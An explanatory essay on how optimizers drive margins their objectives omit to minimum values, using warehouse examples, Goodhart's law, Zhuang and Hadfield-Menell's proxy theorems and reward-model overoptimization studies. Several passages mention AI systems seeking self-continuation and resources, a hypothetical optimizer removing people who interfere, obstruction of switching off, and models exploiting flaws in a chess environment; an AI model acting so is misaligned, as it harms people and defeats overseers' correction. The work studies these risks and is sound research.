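# Whether capable optimizers consume every margin their objectives leave unprotected

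## What does it mean to say that optimizers consume slack?

Slack is whatever stock, capacity, time or distance from a limit a system has beyond what it uses in normal operation. Warehouses, hospital wards, railway timetables and animals' bodies all have slack, and keeping it usually takes resources. According to one argument, any process good enough at raising a score will use up whatever slack the score leaves out. Systems under that pressure would then become fragile, meaning that small or unexpected disturbances would cause them large losses.

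In an invented example, a warehouse ships 100 pallets of pump parts a day and receives 500 every fifth day. Just before each delivery, it still has 300 pallets in stock, which are its slack. Storing them costs 50 cents per pallet per day, or $150 a day in total. The company tells its planner to cut storage costs and requires only that every order be filled when deliveries arrive on schedule. The planner sells the 300 pallets. Costs fall and nothing else changes until a delivery comes three days late. The spare stock would have covered the delay, but now orders for 300 pallets go unfilled. At $200 a pallet in penalties and lost business, the delay costs $60,000.

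The planner is an optimizer, a process that searches for options that score higher on some criterion. The term covers planning teams, solvers (programs that compute the best plan they can find), trained AI models and natural selection. The criterion, here the cost of storage, is the objective. The rule about filling orders is a constraint, a limit the optimizer may not cross whatever the gain. Storage cost is also a proxy, because it stands in for what the company wants, long-term profit, but leaves out the cost of late deliveries. The 300 pallets were an unprotected margin because the objective did not reward keeping them and no constraint required it.

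Optimization power is how far the optimizer can push its score. One source of power is wider search. A planner with a notebook might review the ten most expensive items once a month and never check the pump parts, so the spare pallets stay. Software that checks every item every night will find them. Better models are another source, since a good forecast of demand shows which stock goes unused in an ordinary week. Control is a third, because a planner with authority over the supply contracts can cut margins at the suppliers as well as in the building.

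Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes what tends to happen to proxies under this pressure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) quote the common wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's own version, as Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives it, was that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody puts pressure on them for control.

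Arbital illustrates Goodhart's law with a buffer, the capital reserves that banks hold. If a regulator requires reserves of 3 percent under one exact definition, reserves that meet the definition soon become a much poorer guide to how stable a bank is. Pushing a proxy past the point where it tracks the goal may be merely useless, or it may do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the first case the weak Goodhart's law and the second the strong Goodhart's law.

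### Waste and buffers

Selling the 300 pallets was not obviously a mistake. At $150 a day, the spare stock costs $60,000 over 400 days, as much as one three-day delay costs without it. Keeping the pallets therefore saves money only if such delays happen more often than once in 400 days. If no delay lasts longer than three days, a 301st pallet would be a waste no matter how often the trucks ran late.

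A buffer is slack that somebody holds on purpose to absorb shocks. Waste is slack that takes more resources to maintain than it saves by preventing losses. The two can overlap, as when a manager holds a buffer that is far too large. Slack that nobody intended as protection can also work as a buffer. Research on organizations has long included both views of slack. Bradley (2010), in *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing ‘Tough’ Environments*, describes one line of work in which slack lets a firm live with bad strategy and structure, making it less efficient, and another in which slack helps people cooperate, allows more experiments and cushions the firm against outside shocks.

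In factories, useful slack is easy to confuse with waste. Drucker Forum's *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management* describes the unofficial or half-official stockpiles that used to build up in different parts of a plant. They kept production going while people fixed small supply problems, and they made each part of the plant less dependent on the others. But their purpose was known mainly to the people who kept them, and they appeared in the accounts as a cost.

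Even an official buffer has this difficulty to some degree, because a firm pays for its upkeep every month but benefits only when a shock comes. After a quiet year, the books of a firm with a sensible buffer can look the same as those of a firm with pure waste. Removing slack therefore doesn't by itself show that an optimizer has made a system fragile, since people use optimizers to remove waste. To make that argument, one must also show that optimizers remove buffers worth keeping.

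### Rare events and events outside the model

A planner can lose a useful buffer even when its objective is sound. Suppose the company corrects the objective by charging the planner $200 for every unfilled pallet as well as for storage. From past records, the planner estimates that a three-day delay happens about once in ten years. The expected loss is roughly $16 a day, far below the $150 a day that the stock costs, so the planner sells it. If the truck is late the next week, the planner was unlucky or perhaps made a poor estimate, but it had considered the delay and given it a low probability.

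Now suppose a fire closes the supplier's plant. The planner's model includes trucks running late but no plants or fires, so the fire is an unmodeled contingency, an event or mechanism absent from the optimizer's model. The calculation omitted the fire rather than assigning it a low probability, so the fire added nothing to the expected loss. Raising the charge for unfilled orders from $200 to $2,000 would not have changed that.

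The remedies also differ. More data can correct an estimate that is too low, but to prepare for an event that was left out, somebody has to think of it or people have to keep a margin without any particular event in mind. Spare pallets are of some use here because they cover the first three days of a shortage, whatever caused it. Economists recognize a similar gap in contracts, which cannot specify what should happen in every possible situation. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) draws the parallel with the goals that designers give to AI systems.

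Missing information can therefore cause fragility separately from the objective and optimization power, and it is easy to mistake for either.

### Russell's sentence

The best-known statement of the argument comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a widely used AI textbook. He made it in a reply to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), which Edge.org published in November 2014. In that piece, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier called the fear of intelligent machines a mythology that distracts from more practical dangers.

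In his comment *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) describes a system that optimizes over *n* variables while its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the genie in the lamp and to King Midas, who got what he asked for rather than what he wanted.

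The planner's first objective did not depend on how many days the warehouse could keep shipping without a delivery. That number fell from three to zero, the lowest value allowed by the rule about filling orders. The colour of the racks was also missing from the objective, but it stayed the same. For an optimizer to change an omitted variable, the change has to free something the objective rewards, such as money or space. This is one reason the word "often" in Russell's sentence matters. Another is that his system pushes its score as far as possible, whereas a planner who only had to bring storage costs down to a moderate level could stop with most of the spare stock still in place.

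The sentence also covers extremes in both directions, so an optimizer could build up some margins as well as use them up. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford reprinted the passage along with the two premises that lead up to it. Russell's first premise is that the utility function, the numerical statement of what a system should maximize, may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. His second is that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire physical and computational resources, since both help with its task. A system that gathers resources is building up its own reserves. Russell's reasoning therefore applies to a narrower kind of slack, the margin that other people depend on and the objective leaves out.

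Russell later put the point more briefly in a set of lecture slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. There he refers to omitted elements of human values instead of omitted variables, and says that an optimal policy often sends them to extremes.

### Three claims that people run together

"Optimizers consume slack" can mean at least three things:

- (a) Power alone produces fragility, whatever the objective.
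- (b) Power produces fragility when the objective omits something that people care about.
- (c) The choice of objective explains the fragility, and power only speeds it up.

All three fit the story of the planner and the spare pallets, so one such story cannot decide between them. A comparison could, using identical warehouses whose planners range in power from the notebook to the nightly software. Half the planners would work to an objective that counts the cost of unfilled orders, and half to one that omits it. Each planner would keep making changes until it could find no more. An experimenter would then put every warehouse through the same disturbances, chosen beforehand, and add up the losses.

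| Claim | When the objective counts unfilled orders | When the objective omits them |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Power alone | Stronger planners leave larger losses | Stronger planners leave larger losses |
| (b) Power together with an omission | Stronger planners leave no larger losses | Stronger planners leave larger losses, however long the weaker ones carry on |
| (c) Objective, with power as speed | Stronger planners leave no larger losses | All planners end with the same losses, and stronger ones get there sooner |

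The comparison has to wait until the planners finish, because claims (b) and (c) look alike early on. After a month, the software has stripped every rack and the notebook planner has dealt with ten items. If the notebook planner strips the same racks within five years, more power only made the process faster. But if some savings depend on combinations that no one could find with a notebook, or on contracts that the planner has no authority to change, the weaker planner will never remove that slack, and power made a lasting difference. The answer may well vary from margin to margin, with (c) true of slack that anyone can find and (b) true of slack that takes skill or authority to remove.

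An example in *Don't Over-Optimize Things*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is closer to (b). Bob is trying to get Alice to a hotel as fast as possible. He first plans a helicopter trip using a proper helipad, then one using the nearest patch of land, and then a flight on a private jet that uses the street as a runway, with an instructor to parachute Alice onto the hotel roof. His plans get worse as he works harder on them, which the essay explains by saying that he only partly understands what the trip is for. Someone with the same instructions and less imagination would have called a taxi, and more time to plan would not have led them to the parachute.

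Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reject (a) in passing, writing that the assumption that better optimization produces more value is "surely justified" if the objective fully represents what people want. They focus on incomplete objectives and prove that, under stated conditions, optimization drives the omitted attributes to their lowest possible values.

Russell's view is harder to classify. In a later essay for Edge, he complained that AI researchers, like economists and statisticians, take the utility function as given, and so can praise a machine's decisions while conceding that "it's the utility function that's wrong". That concession is close to (c), and Russell objected to its use as an excuse. He also wrote that nobody yet understands how much better decision-making raises the risk from small errors in the values a machine works with. Whether (b) or (c) is right depends largely on the answer,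 and his slides list, as work to be done, an analysis of potential loss as a function of both the error in the objective and the agent's intelligence.

Any such test needs two precautions. First, the list of losses that a complete objective must count has to be fixed in advance. After a failure, one can always find something the objective did not mention, and counting each such discovery as an omission makes (a) false by definition. Second, failures caused by missing information should not count as support for (a). A planner whose objective penalizes unfilled orders, but whose model contains no plant fires, will sell the spare pallets and may look like such support. The check is to add the fire to the model, with a realistic probability, and run the planner again. If it now buys back stock, the fault was in the model. Support for (a) would require a planner that has the event in its model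 and the loss in its objective, and still leaves the warehouse more fragile as the planner becomes more powerful.

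## When does an optimizer run an unprotected margin down to its minimum?

Russell says that omitted variables "often" go to extremes, but he doesn't say which ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell answer this for a simple mathematical model in which a person can change the world only through a robot, their word for any AI agent.

The state of this world is a list of L numbers. Each number measures an attribute that the person values, and more of an attribute is always better. The person's true utility depends on all L attributes, while the robot's proxy depends on only J of them, with J smaller than L, and rises with each one. Every attribute has a lower bound. Raising any attribute uses some of a shared resource, and total use cannot exceed a fixed amount. The robot changes the world gradually within these limits until the proxy is as high as it can go.

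By Theorem 1, if the robot settles in some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there. If one omitted attribute, say days of spare stock, were still above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy score, which would free some of the resource. Spending that resource on an attribute in the proxy would raise the score, so the robot would not yet have settled.

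The theorem holds however the robot searches, as long as it finishes the search. A weaker robot in this model is only slower, so the theorem cannot help decide between claims (b) and (c).

Theorem 1 also does not establish any harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and add that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a case where maximizing a proxy is not harmful. Two attributes can add up to at most 5, true utility counts the second double, and the proxy includes only the second. The optimizer drives the first attribute to zero and the second to 5, which is also the best outcome for the person. Similarly, an empty shelf is the right result if the spare pallets were waste.

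### Four attributes and one limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, while well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

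Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and all four start at 5. Their total is then 20, the highest the limit allows. The table shows the system taking equal amounts from diversity and well-being and dividing what this frees between the other two.

| Diversity and well-being, each | Revenue and engagement, each | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 11.7 | 19.7 |
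| 3 | 6.40 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 2 | 6.78 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 7.00 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 0 | 7.07 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first step down raises the proxy by 1.7 and lowers total utility by 0.3, while the last step raises the proxy by only 0.14 and lowers total utility by 1.86. Anyone judging by total utility would refuse the last step, but the optimizer takes it because the proxy still goes up.

Now suppose the designers require diversity and well-being to each be at least 3. The optimum moves to the third row, where the total is 18.8, so the floor prevents about four fifths of the loss. Both attributes still fall to exactly 3, because the margin above the floor is unprotected. If the designers chose 3 because trouble starts at 2.9, the remaining margin is 0.1.

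Optimizing the same proxy can raise total utility at first. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start their system from a chronological or random ranking, with high diversity and well-being, total utility rises before it levels off and falls. For instance, if revenue and engagement start at 2 and diversity and well-being at 6.78, the total climbs from 17.6 to 20 as all four approach 5, then falls to 14.1, as in the table. In their own runs, every pair of proxy attributes eventually led to a loss of utility.

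### How far there is to fall

Theorem 2 concerns the size of the loss. It assumes, loosely, that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. If so, then for any level of utility, however bad, there is a lower bound low enough that optimizing the proxy eventually brings utility down to that level or below it. If the assumption fails, there is some proxy and some way of optimizing it for which this result does not hold.

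The loss usually comes from diminishing returns. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, lists a set of conditions sufficient to produce it. Each attribute adds less utility as it grows, with the gain per unit shrinking toward zero, but every unit costs at least some fixed amount of resources. An attribute's cost and value do not depend on the levels of the others. The minimum values are low enough to allow real damage. Under these conditions, the gains from the proxy attributes shrink, while the losses continue as long as an omitted attribute can still fall.

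Optimizing the proxy can therefore be harmless when the unprotected attribute cannot fall far. Neth gives an example with two attributes, *x* and *y*, that cannot fall below zero. True utility is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, and the resource limit is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The optimizer always ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero. If both attributes start at 3, true utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. If both start at 2, it rises from 4 to about 4.25.

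The second start looks better partly because it uses only 8 of the 20 units of the resource. The optimizer could therefore raise *x* to 4 without reducing *y*, for a total of 6. Comparing only the beginning and the end hides the bad trade that follows, in which the optimizer gives up all of *y* to raise *x* from 4 to 4.25.

Reaching the bound matters because of its effect on people. When a warehouse has no spare pallets, some pump parts arrive late, but patients may die if a hospital has no spare oxygen and a delivery is late.

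Neth argues that Theorem 2 does not capture when proxies do harm, because its condition excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value. A proxy can do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Combined with Theorem 1, this guarantees that an optimizer that finishes will leave people worse off than before. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best achievable states have some omitted attribute above its minimum. It guarantees that the optimizer misses the best outcome, though the result may still be an improvement on today.

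For slack, Actual Balance is close to the distinction between a buffer and waste. The question is whether a warehouse with no spare pallets would be worse than the present one, no matter how the company used the savings. The answer depends on how often deliveries are late and what the delays cost, so the mathematics cannot settle it.

### Corners and curves

Much planning software solves linear programs, in which the objective and all the limits are weighted sums. Suppose a warehouse has room for 400 pallets. Each pallet of valves earns $3 a week. The planner values each pallet of spare pump parts at $1 a week, an estimate of what the parts save when a delivery is late. On a graph with valves on one axis and pump parts on the other, the possible plans form a triangle whose corners are an empty warehouse, 400 pallets of valves and 400 pallets of pump parts.

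Plans that earn the same amount lie on a straight line. Sliding that line outward raises earnings, and the last point of the triangle it touches is a corner, here 400 pallets of valves and no pump parts. Two limits bind at this corner because the floor is full and the stock of pump parts cannot go below zero. The same is true of larger problems. With 50 variables, at least 50 limits bind at every corner, so a typical answer has many margins at exactly zero.

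The pump parts disappeared here even though the objective gave them some value. Raising that value from $1 to $2.90 would change nothing, but at $3.10 the answer would jump to 400 pallets of pump parts and no valves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar jump in an AI agent's behaviour. In its main example, the proxy reward is correct except at one state, which is useful only as a step toward the real goal. The proxy gives that state one twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. An agent that maximizes its average reward stays at the intermediate state forever, because moving on would commit it to a very long wait elsewhere.

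An optimizer can settle on a compromise instead when each further unit of an attribute uses more of a shared resource than the one before. In the recommendation example, that resource is attention, and the first units of diversity use almost none of it. Suppose the designers give diversity and well-being half the weight of revenue and engagement. The optimum is then 6.32 each for revenue and engagement and 3.16 each for diversity and well-being. The total is 19.0, slightly higher than with the floor of 3. Even a weight of one tenth would preserve about 0.7 each of diversity and well-being. But they need some weight, because in the original example, where attention use rose in the same way, they had none and fell to zero.

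Including every attribute in the objective doesn't guarantee that each is protected either. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that rise with everything people value but trade one thing for another at the wrong rate. Optimizing such a proxy always leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states where one attribute can rise only if another falls. The frontier can include very bad states, and Cross and colleagues prove that every point on it is the optimum of some proxy of this kind. In their restaurant example, an agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may sacrifice satisfaction completely. They leave open how likely training is to produce a proxy with such a bad optimum.

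### Margins that do not compete

Rohin Shah, editor of the Alignment Newsletter, says the AI system in this model takes the resources that supported an omitted attribute and uses them elsewhere. The argument behind Theorem 1 fails when there is nothing useful to take, as with the colour of the warehouse racks.

Suppose the spare pump parts now earn nothing and the warehouse can sell only 250 pallets of valves. The best possible score is $750 a week, and any plan with 250 pallets of valves reaches it, whether the other 150 places hold pump parts or stand empty. Because these plans tie, what happens to the spare stock depends on the solver's method.

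The simplex method, which moves from corner to corner, ends with either no pump parts or 150 pallets of them. Interior-point methods move through the inside of the region. Güler et al., in *Degeneracy in interior point methods*, explain that many of these methods converge to the analytic centre of the tied solutions, a kind of midpoint away from the limits, which here is 75 pallets. *Determine the solution from the optimal facet in LP*, a support page from the solver maker Gurobi, gives the same account of the company's barrier method, which lands strictly between the tied corners.

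Two solvers can both find an optimal solution to the same problem and still leave different amounts of slack. But slack that remains only because removing it wouldn't improve the objective is easily lost. A storage charge of one cent per pallet would break the tie, and both solvers would then leave the shelf empty.

Other margins survive because they help the objective. A delivery firm that schedules its drivers to maximize parcels per week would gain hours by cutting their rest, but exhausted drivers deliver fewer parcels, so the best schedule includes some rest. In the model's terms, rest produces some of the shared resource as well as using it. The firm would still schedule only the amount of rest that maximizes parcels, which may be less than the drivers need to stay healthy.

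A margin may also be beyond the optimizer's control, or be growing for unrelated reasons. Neth accepts that lack of control could prevent an optimizer from minimizing everything its proxy omits, but thinks it unwise to assume this will always be the case. Theorem 1 describes how the process ends, but Neth points out that without further assumptions it implies nothing about how soon it ends.

### Aiming for a target

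An objective can also be to hit an ordinary value rather than to maximize or minimize something. A planner told to ship exactly 100 pallets a day could apparently do so and leave the rest of the company alone.

Uncertainty undermines this reassurance. Suppose the planner's penalty each day is the square of the difference between actual shipments and 100. Its expected score is then

−(average shipments − 100)² − variance of shipments,

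where the variance is the average squared distance of daily shipments from their own average. Sensible management can bring the average to 100 and the first term to zero. The second term stays as long as trucks break down and orders fluctuate.

If shipments are 90 on half the days and 110 on the others, the variance is 100. Spare stock and standby trucks might narrow the range to between 99 and 101 and cut the variance to 1. Narrowing the range again, to between 99.9 and 100.1, would reduce the variance by another 0.99. A variance this close to zero is itself an extreme value, and a sufficiently capable optimizer might pursue it by building excess capacity, taking control of its suppliers and removing people who could interfere.

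This planner would hoard the pump parts that the cost-cutting planner sold. It would build up slack around its own target by drawing down whatever its objective left out, such as the company's cash or the suppliers' ability to serve other customers. A modest target therefore protects other margins only if the optimizer is allowed to stop when it is close enough, or if the remaining improvements need nothing that other people rely on.

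### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is to hold every omitted attribute at its current level. If the proxy measures true utility when those attributes are fixed, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. Suppose revenue starts at 7, engagement at 1, and diversity and well-being at 5 each, for a total of 18. With diversity and well-being fixed, the system can only trade revenue for engagement, and it brings both to 5. The total rises to 20 instead of falling to 14.1.

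In practice, this requires a robot to avoid affecting a large and partly unknown set of attributes, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult. Neth adds that people often leave attributes out of a proxy because they cannot measure them, and it is hard to hold something constant without measuring it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that if an agent's capabilities are limited enough, some imperfect proxy will still improve on the status quo, which also supports restraint.

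The second remedy is for the person to respond to changing conditions by either giving the robot a new proxy or switching it off at regular intervals. If the robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from omitted attributes only what it can use to raise the proxy.

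With such a robot, the person can choose the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource, which in the recommendation example are the scarcest ones. When revenue and engagement stand at 2 and the other two attributes at 6.78, revenue and engagement are the right proxy, and raising them improves the total until all four reach 5. The person must then stop the robot, because the same proxy becomes harmful beyond that point. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the person to react, and it must not obstruct the change of proxy.

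Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, the proxy contains the attribute that adds the most utility per unit of resource and the one that adds the least, while the robot holds everything else fixed. If the assumptions of Theorem 2 hold and utility and costs are smooth and suitably curved, this process converges to the best achievable state. Neth objects that choosing those two attributes requires measuring all of them and knowing how much each contributes to true utility, and that anyone who could do this would hardly need a proxy.

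Neth suggests a less demanding approach, "chill optimization", in which people use the best proxy they have, watch whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stop when they get worse. People don't have to measure each attribute, but Neth warns that the effects may be delayed and may have causes other than the optimizer. Delay is a particular problem for buffers, because nobody notices a missing one until a shock comes.

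## Does stronger optimization do more damage?

Theorem 1 applies to an optimizer that has finished optimizing, but most planners stop sooner. For them, each extra bit of search may still help people, stop helping them or start to hurt them, depending on how the proxy diverges from the goal.

### Four ways a proxy can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four effects by which optimization breaks the link between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

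The regressional effect can arise from noise in the estimates alone. Suppose a planner estimates how much the company would save by selling the spare pallets of each of 200 stock items, then sells where the estimates are highest. A high estimate comes partly from a real saving and partly from overestimation. The spare stock that gets sold will therefore tend to be more useful than estimated.

The extremal effect appears when optimization leads to conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose a company's extra profit rises steadily as it sells its spare stock, peaks when 90 percent is gone, and then falls in a straight line to zero at 100 percent, because with no spare stock every late delivery stops the business. An analyst with evenly spread data fits a straight line that starts at zero. The line predicts that selling everything will bring in 95 percent of the best possible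 profit, but the true figure is zero. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, a 2026 paper, gives this example without the business setting. If the peak were at 99 percent, the line would fit the data even better on average but would still be completely wrong at 100 percent, the point the optimizer picks.

In the causal effect, the optimizer's action changes the relationship it relies on. A company notices that its supplier fills rush orders within a day, so it sells its spare stock and relies on rush orders instead. But the supplier was fast because it had idle machines, and the new orders keep those machines busy. The company's records of past deliveries were accurate, but they no longer predict how quickly the supplier will fill an order.

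The adversarial effect comes from other people's responses to the proxy. If head office pays a bonus to warehouse managers who hold three days of stock, some will qualify by holding obsolete parts that nobody will order.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the regressional effect as the easiest to beat and the extremal effect as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as optimization increases. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* replies that the regressional effect doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about, and the arithmetic of noisy choices gives some support to that objection.

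### Picking the highest estimate

Suppose a company is reviewing proposals to trim its stock. A proposal's true yearly value counts both the storage it saves and the late orders it causes. Across proposals, this value is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1,000. The planner's estimate equals the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. The planner picks the proposal with the highest estimate.

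With 10 proposals, the winning estimate averages about $2,180 and the winning proposal's true value about $1,090. With 1,000 proposals, the averages are about $4,580 and $2,290. Value and error have the same spread, so on average each accounts for half of any estimate. The stronger search roughly doubles both the overestimate and the true value, so the company is still better off.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this gap in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that someone who picks the proposal with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The proposal that looks best has at least as high an estimate as the one that really is best, and at most as high a true value, so its overestimate is at least as large. The overestimate of the truly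 best proposal averages zero, so the overestimate of the chosen one averages zero or more.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options clearly differ. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 when all three have the same true value. Smith and Winkler corrected the first figure in 2007, after an error in their simulation had led them to report 0.22 in the original paper. The curse is also weaker when all the estimates share an error, because a shared error doesn't change which option ranks highest.

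The remedy is to shrink the estimates toward what one would have expected without them. In the stock example this means halving them all, which corrects the forecast without changing the ranking, so the planner had already made the best available choice. The harm comes if somebody uses the uncorrected number to set a margin, for instance by releasing $4,580 from the cash reserve when only $2,290 should be expected.

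The ranking does change when some estimates are less reliable than others. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) discusses a rule that subtracts a multiple of the error's standard deviation from each estimate. Such a rule would favour trimming stock whose use the company understands over removing a buffer that no shock has yet tested.

### When a few errors are enormous

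Now suppose that one proposal in 1,000 also contains a gross error. For example, somebody might have entered a supplier's 30-day lead time as 3 days, which makes the stock that covers it look useless. Each gross error adds at least $20,000 to the estimate, and errors above any given size are eight times as common as errors above twice that size. Errors with this pattern follow a power law, which has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve.

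| Proposals searched | True value of the winner, normal errors only | True value of the winner, with rare slips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,100 | $1,100 |
| 100 | $1,800 | $1,600 |
| 1,000 | $2,300 | $900 |
| 10,000 | $2,700 | $100 |

A planner that considers 100 proposals has a 90 percent chance of finding no data-entry mistakes among them. With 1,000 proposals the chance falls to 37 percent. With 10,000 there are about ten mistakes, and the planner almost always picks a proposal that contains one. That proposal's estimated value is huge, but its true value is about that of a proposal drawn at random.

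Wider search did this damage only because the planner was wrong about the errors. A planner who knew about the slips could discard every estimate above $10,000 and keep searching, and the winner from 10,000 proposals would again be worth about $2,700. The example is closer to the plant fire, where the planner's model left something out, so it doesn't support claim (a), that power alone produces fragility.

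### Weak, benign and strong forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse this pattern in general. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. They then keep only the fraction α of options that score highest on M, and study how the correlation between M and G within that group changes as α shrinks. The correlation goes to zero in the weak form of Goodhart's law and becomes negative in the strong form.

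When G and ξ are independent, which form applies depends on their tails. With normal errors, the correlation fades extremely slowly while the expected goal keeps rising. With power-law errors and a goal confined between 0 and 1, the expected goal rises and then falls back to its level without optimization, as in the slip example. If both follow power laws, the measure remains excellent as long as the goal has the thicker tail, because an extreme score then usually comes from an extremely good option.

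Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study E[G | M > m], the average value of the goal G among options whose score M exceeds a threshold m, as m rises to its limit. In their benign form, the correlation goes to zero but this average still rises to the highest value G can take. In the weak form, the average stays below some level short of that maximum. In the strong form, it falls to the minimum. The two papers therefore label some of the same cases differently.

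| Goal and error | Average goal as the threshold rises | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal, independent | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign |
| Goal uniform from 0 to 1, error exponential, independent | Levels off below 1 | Weak | Weak |
| Goal uniform from 0 to 1, error power-law, independent | Rises, then returns to 1/2 | Strong | Weak |
| Goal exponential, error heavy-tailed and largest where the goal is low | Falls to 0 | – | Strong |

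El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rough limit on how selective one can be when errors have thick tails. A correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal would justify narrowing the options only to about the top half, and safely picking the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. This limit is very cautious in some cases. In one of their own examples, where goal and error both follow power laws, harm should have begun when selecting about one in 256 options, but it began only at about one in 4 million.

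### Errors that are largest where buffers matter

Independence is a strong assumption for slack. A company knows fairly well what happens when it trims stock that turns over every week, but much less about what happens when it trims a buffer against rare shortages, because its records contain few such shortages.

Suppose half of all proposals remove waste and gain $1,000, and the other half strip useful buffers and lose $1,000. Estimates of these gains and losses have normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of $1,000 for the first group and $2,000 for the second. Among proposals with an estimated gain of $2,000, 79 percent remove waste. The share falls to 67 percent at $3,000, 34 percent at $4,000, and less than 1 percent at $6,000. A planner who picks the highest estimate among ten proposals will therefore usually choose one that removes waste. Software that searches a million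 will find much higher estimates, so its choice will almost always strip a buffer.

This example has no heavy tails. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove the general version for normal errors whose spread depends on the true value. As selection gets stricter, the winner's true value approaches whichever value has the widest spread of errors, even if that is worse than a random choice. This happens because a wide bell curve eventually lies above a narrow one as you move right, however much higher the narrow one's mean is.

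Dependence between the error and the goal can do even more damage when tails are heavy. In one construction by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is slightly thicker where the goal is lower. Optimizing the measure then drives the goal toward minus infinity. Thicker tails don't always make the damage faster. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, large errors occur with small values of the goal, and the goal falls faster when the error's tail is thinner.

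The harmful dependence concerns options whose effects people have seldom observed, so ordinary validation is poorly suited to revealing it. Whether planners' estimates have this pattern is an empirical question, and the evidence so far comes mostly from language models.

### What happened in experiments

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that learns from people's judgments to score answers as a proxy for what people would think of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of optimizing hard for this score. Collecting human judgments throughout would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labeled pairs of answers with the gold model, trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels, and optimized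 a language model's answers against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

They used two methods. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To compare the methods, they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n this is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

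- *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-n,
- *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning,

with different fitted values of α and β for each method and proxy. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/2β. With invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the gain is 0.57 for ten answers and 0.87 for 1,000, and it peaks at 0.90 for about 22,000. Most of the benefit comes early, and the curve is nearly flat around its peak.

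Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy models gave higher peaks. Enlarging the optimized language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters reduced the gain from optimization, but at a given amount of optimization the more capable model didn't overoptimize noticeably more. They warned against extrapolating from this result because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Newer models have found such strategies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites reasoning models that exploited flaws in a chess environment when they were losing.

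In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the capability of agents trained on flawed rewards. They changed network size, training length, action precision and observation noise in simulations that included road traffic, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and a video game. More capable agents often got higher proxy rewards but lower true rewards than weaker ones, and in some cases this shift happened abruptly as capability increased.

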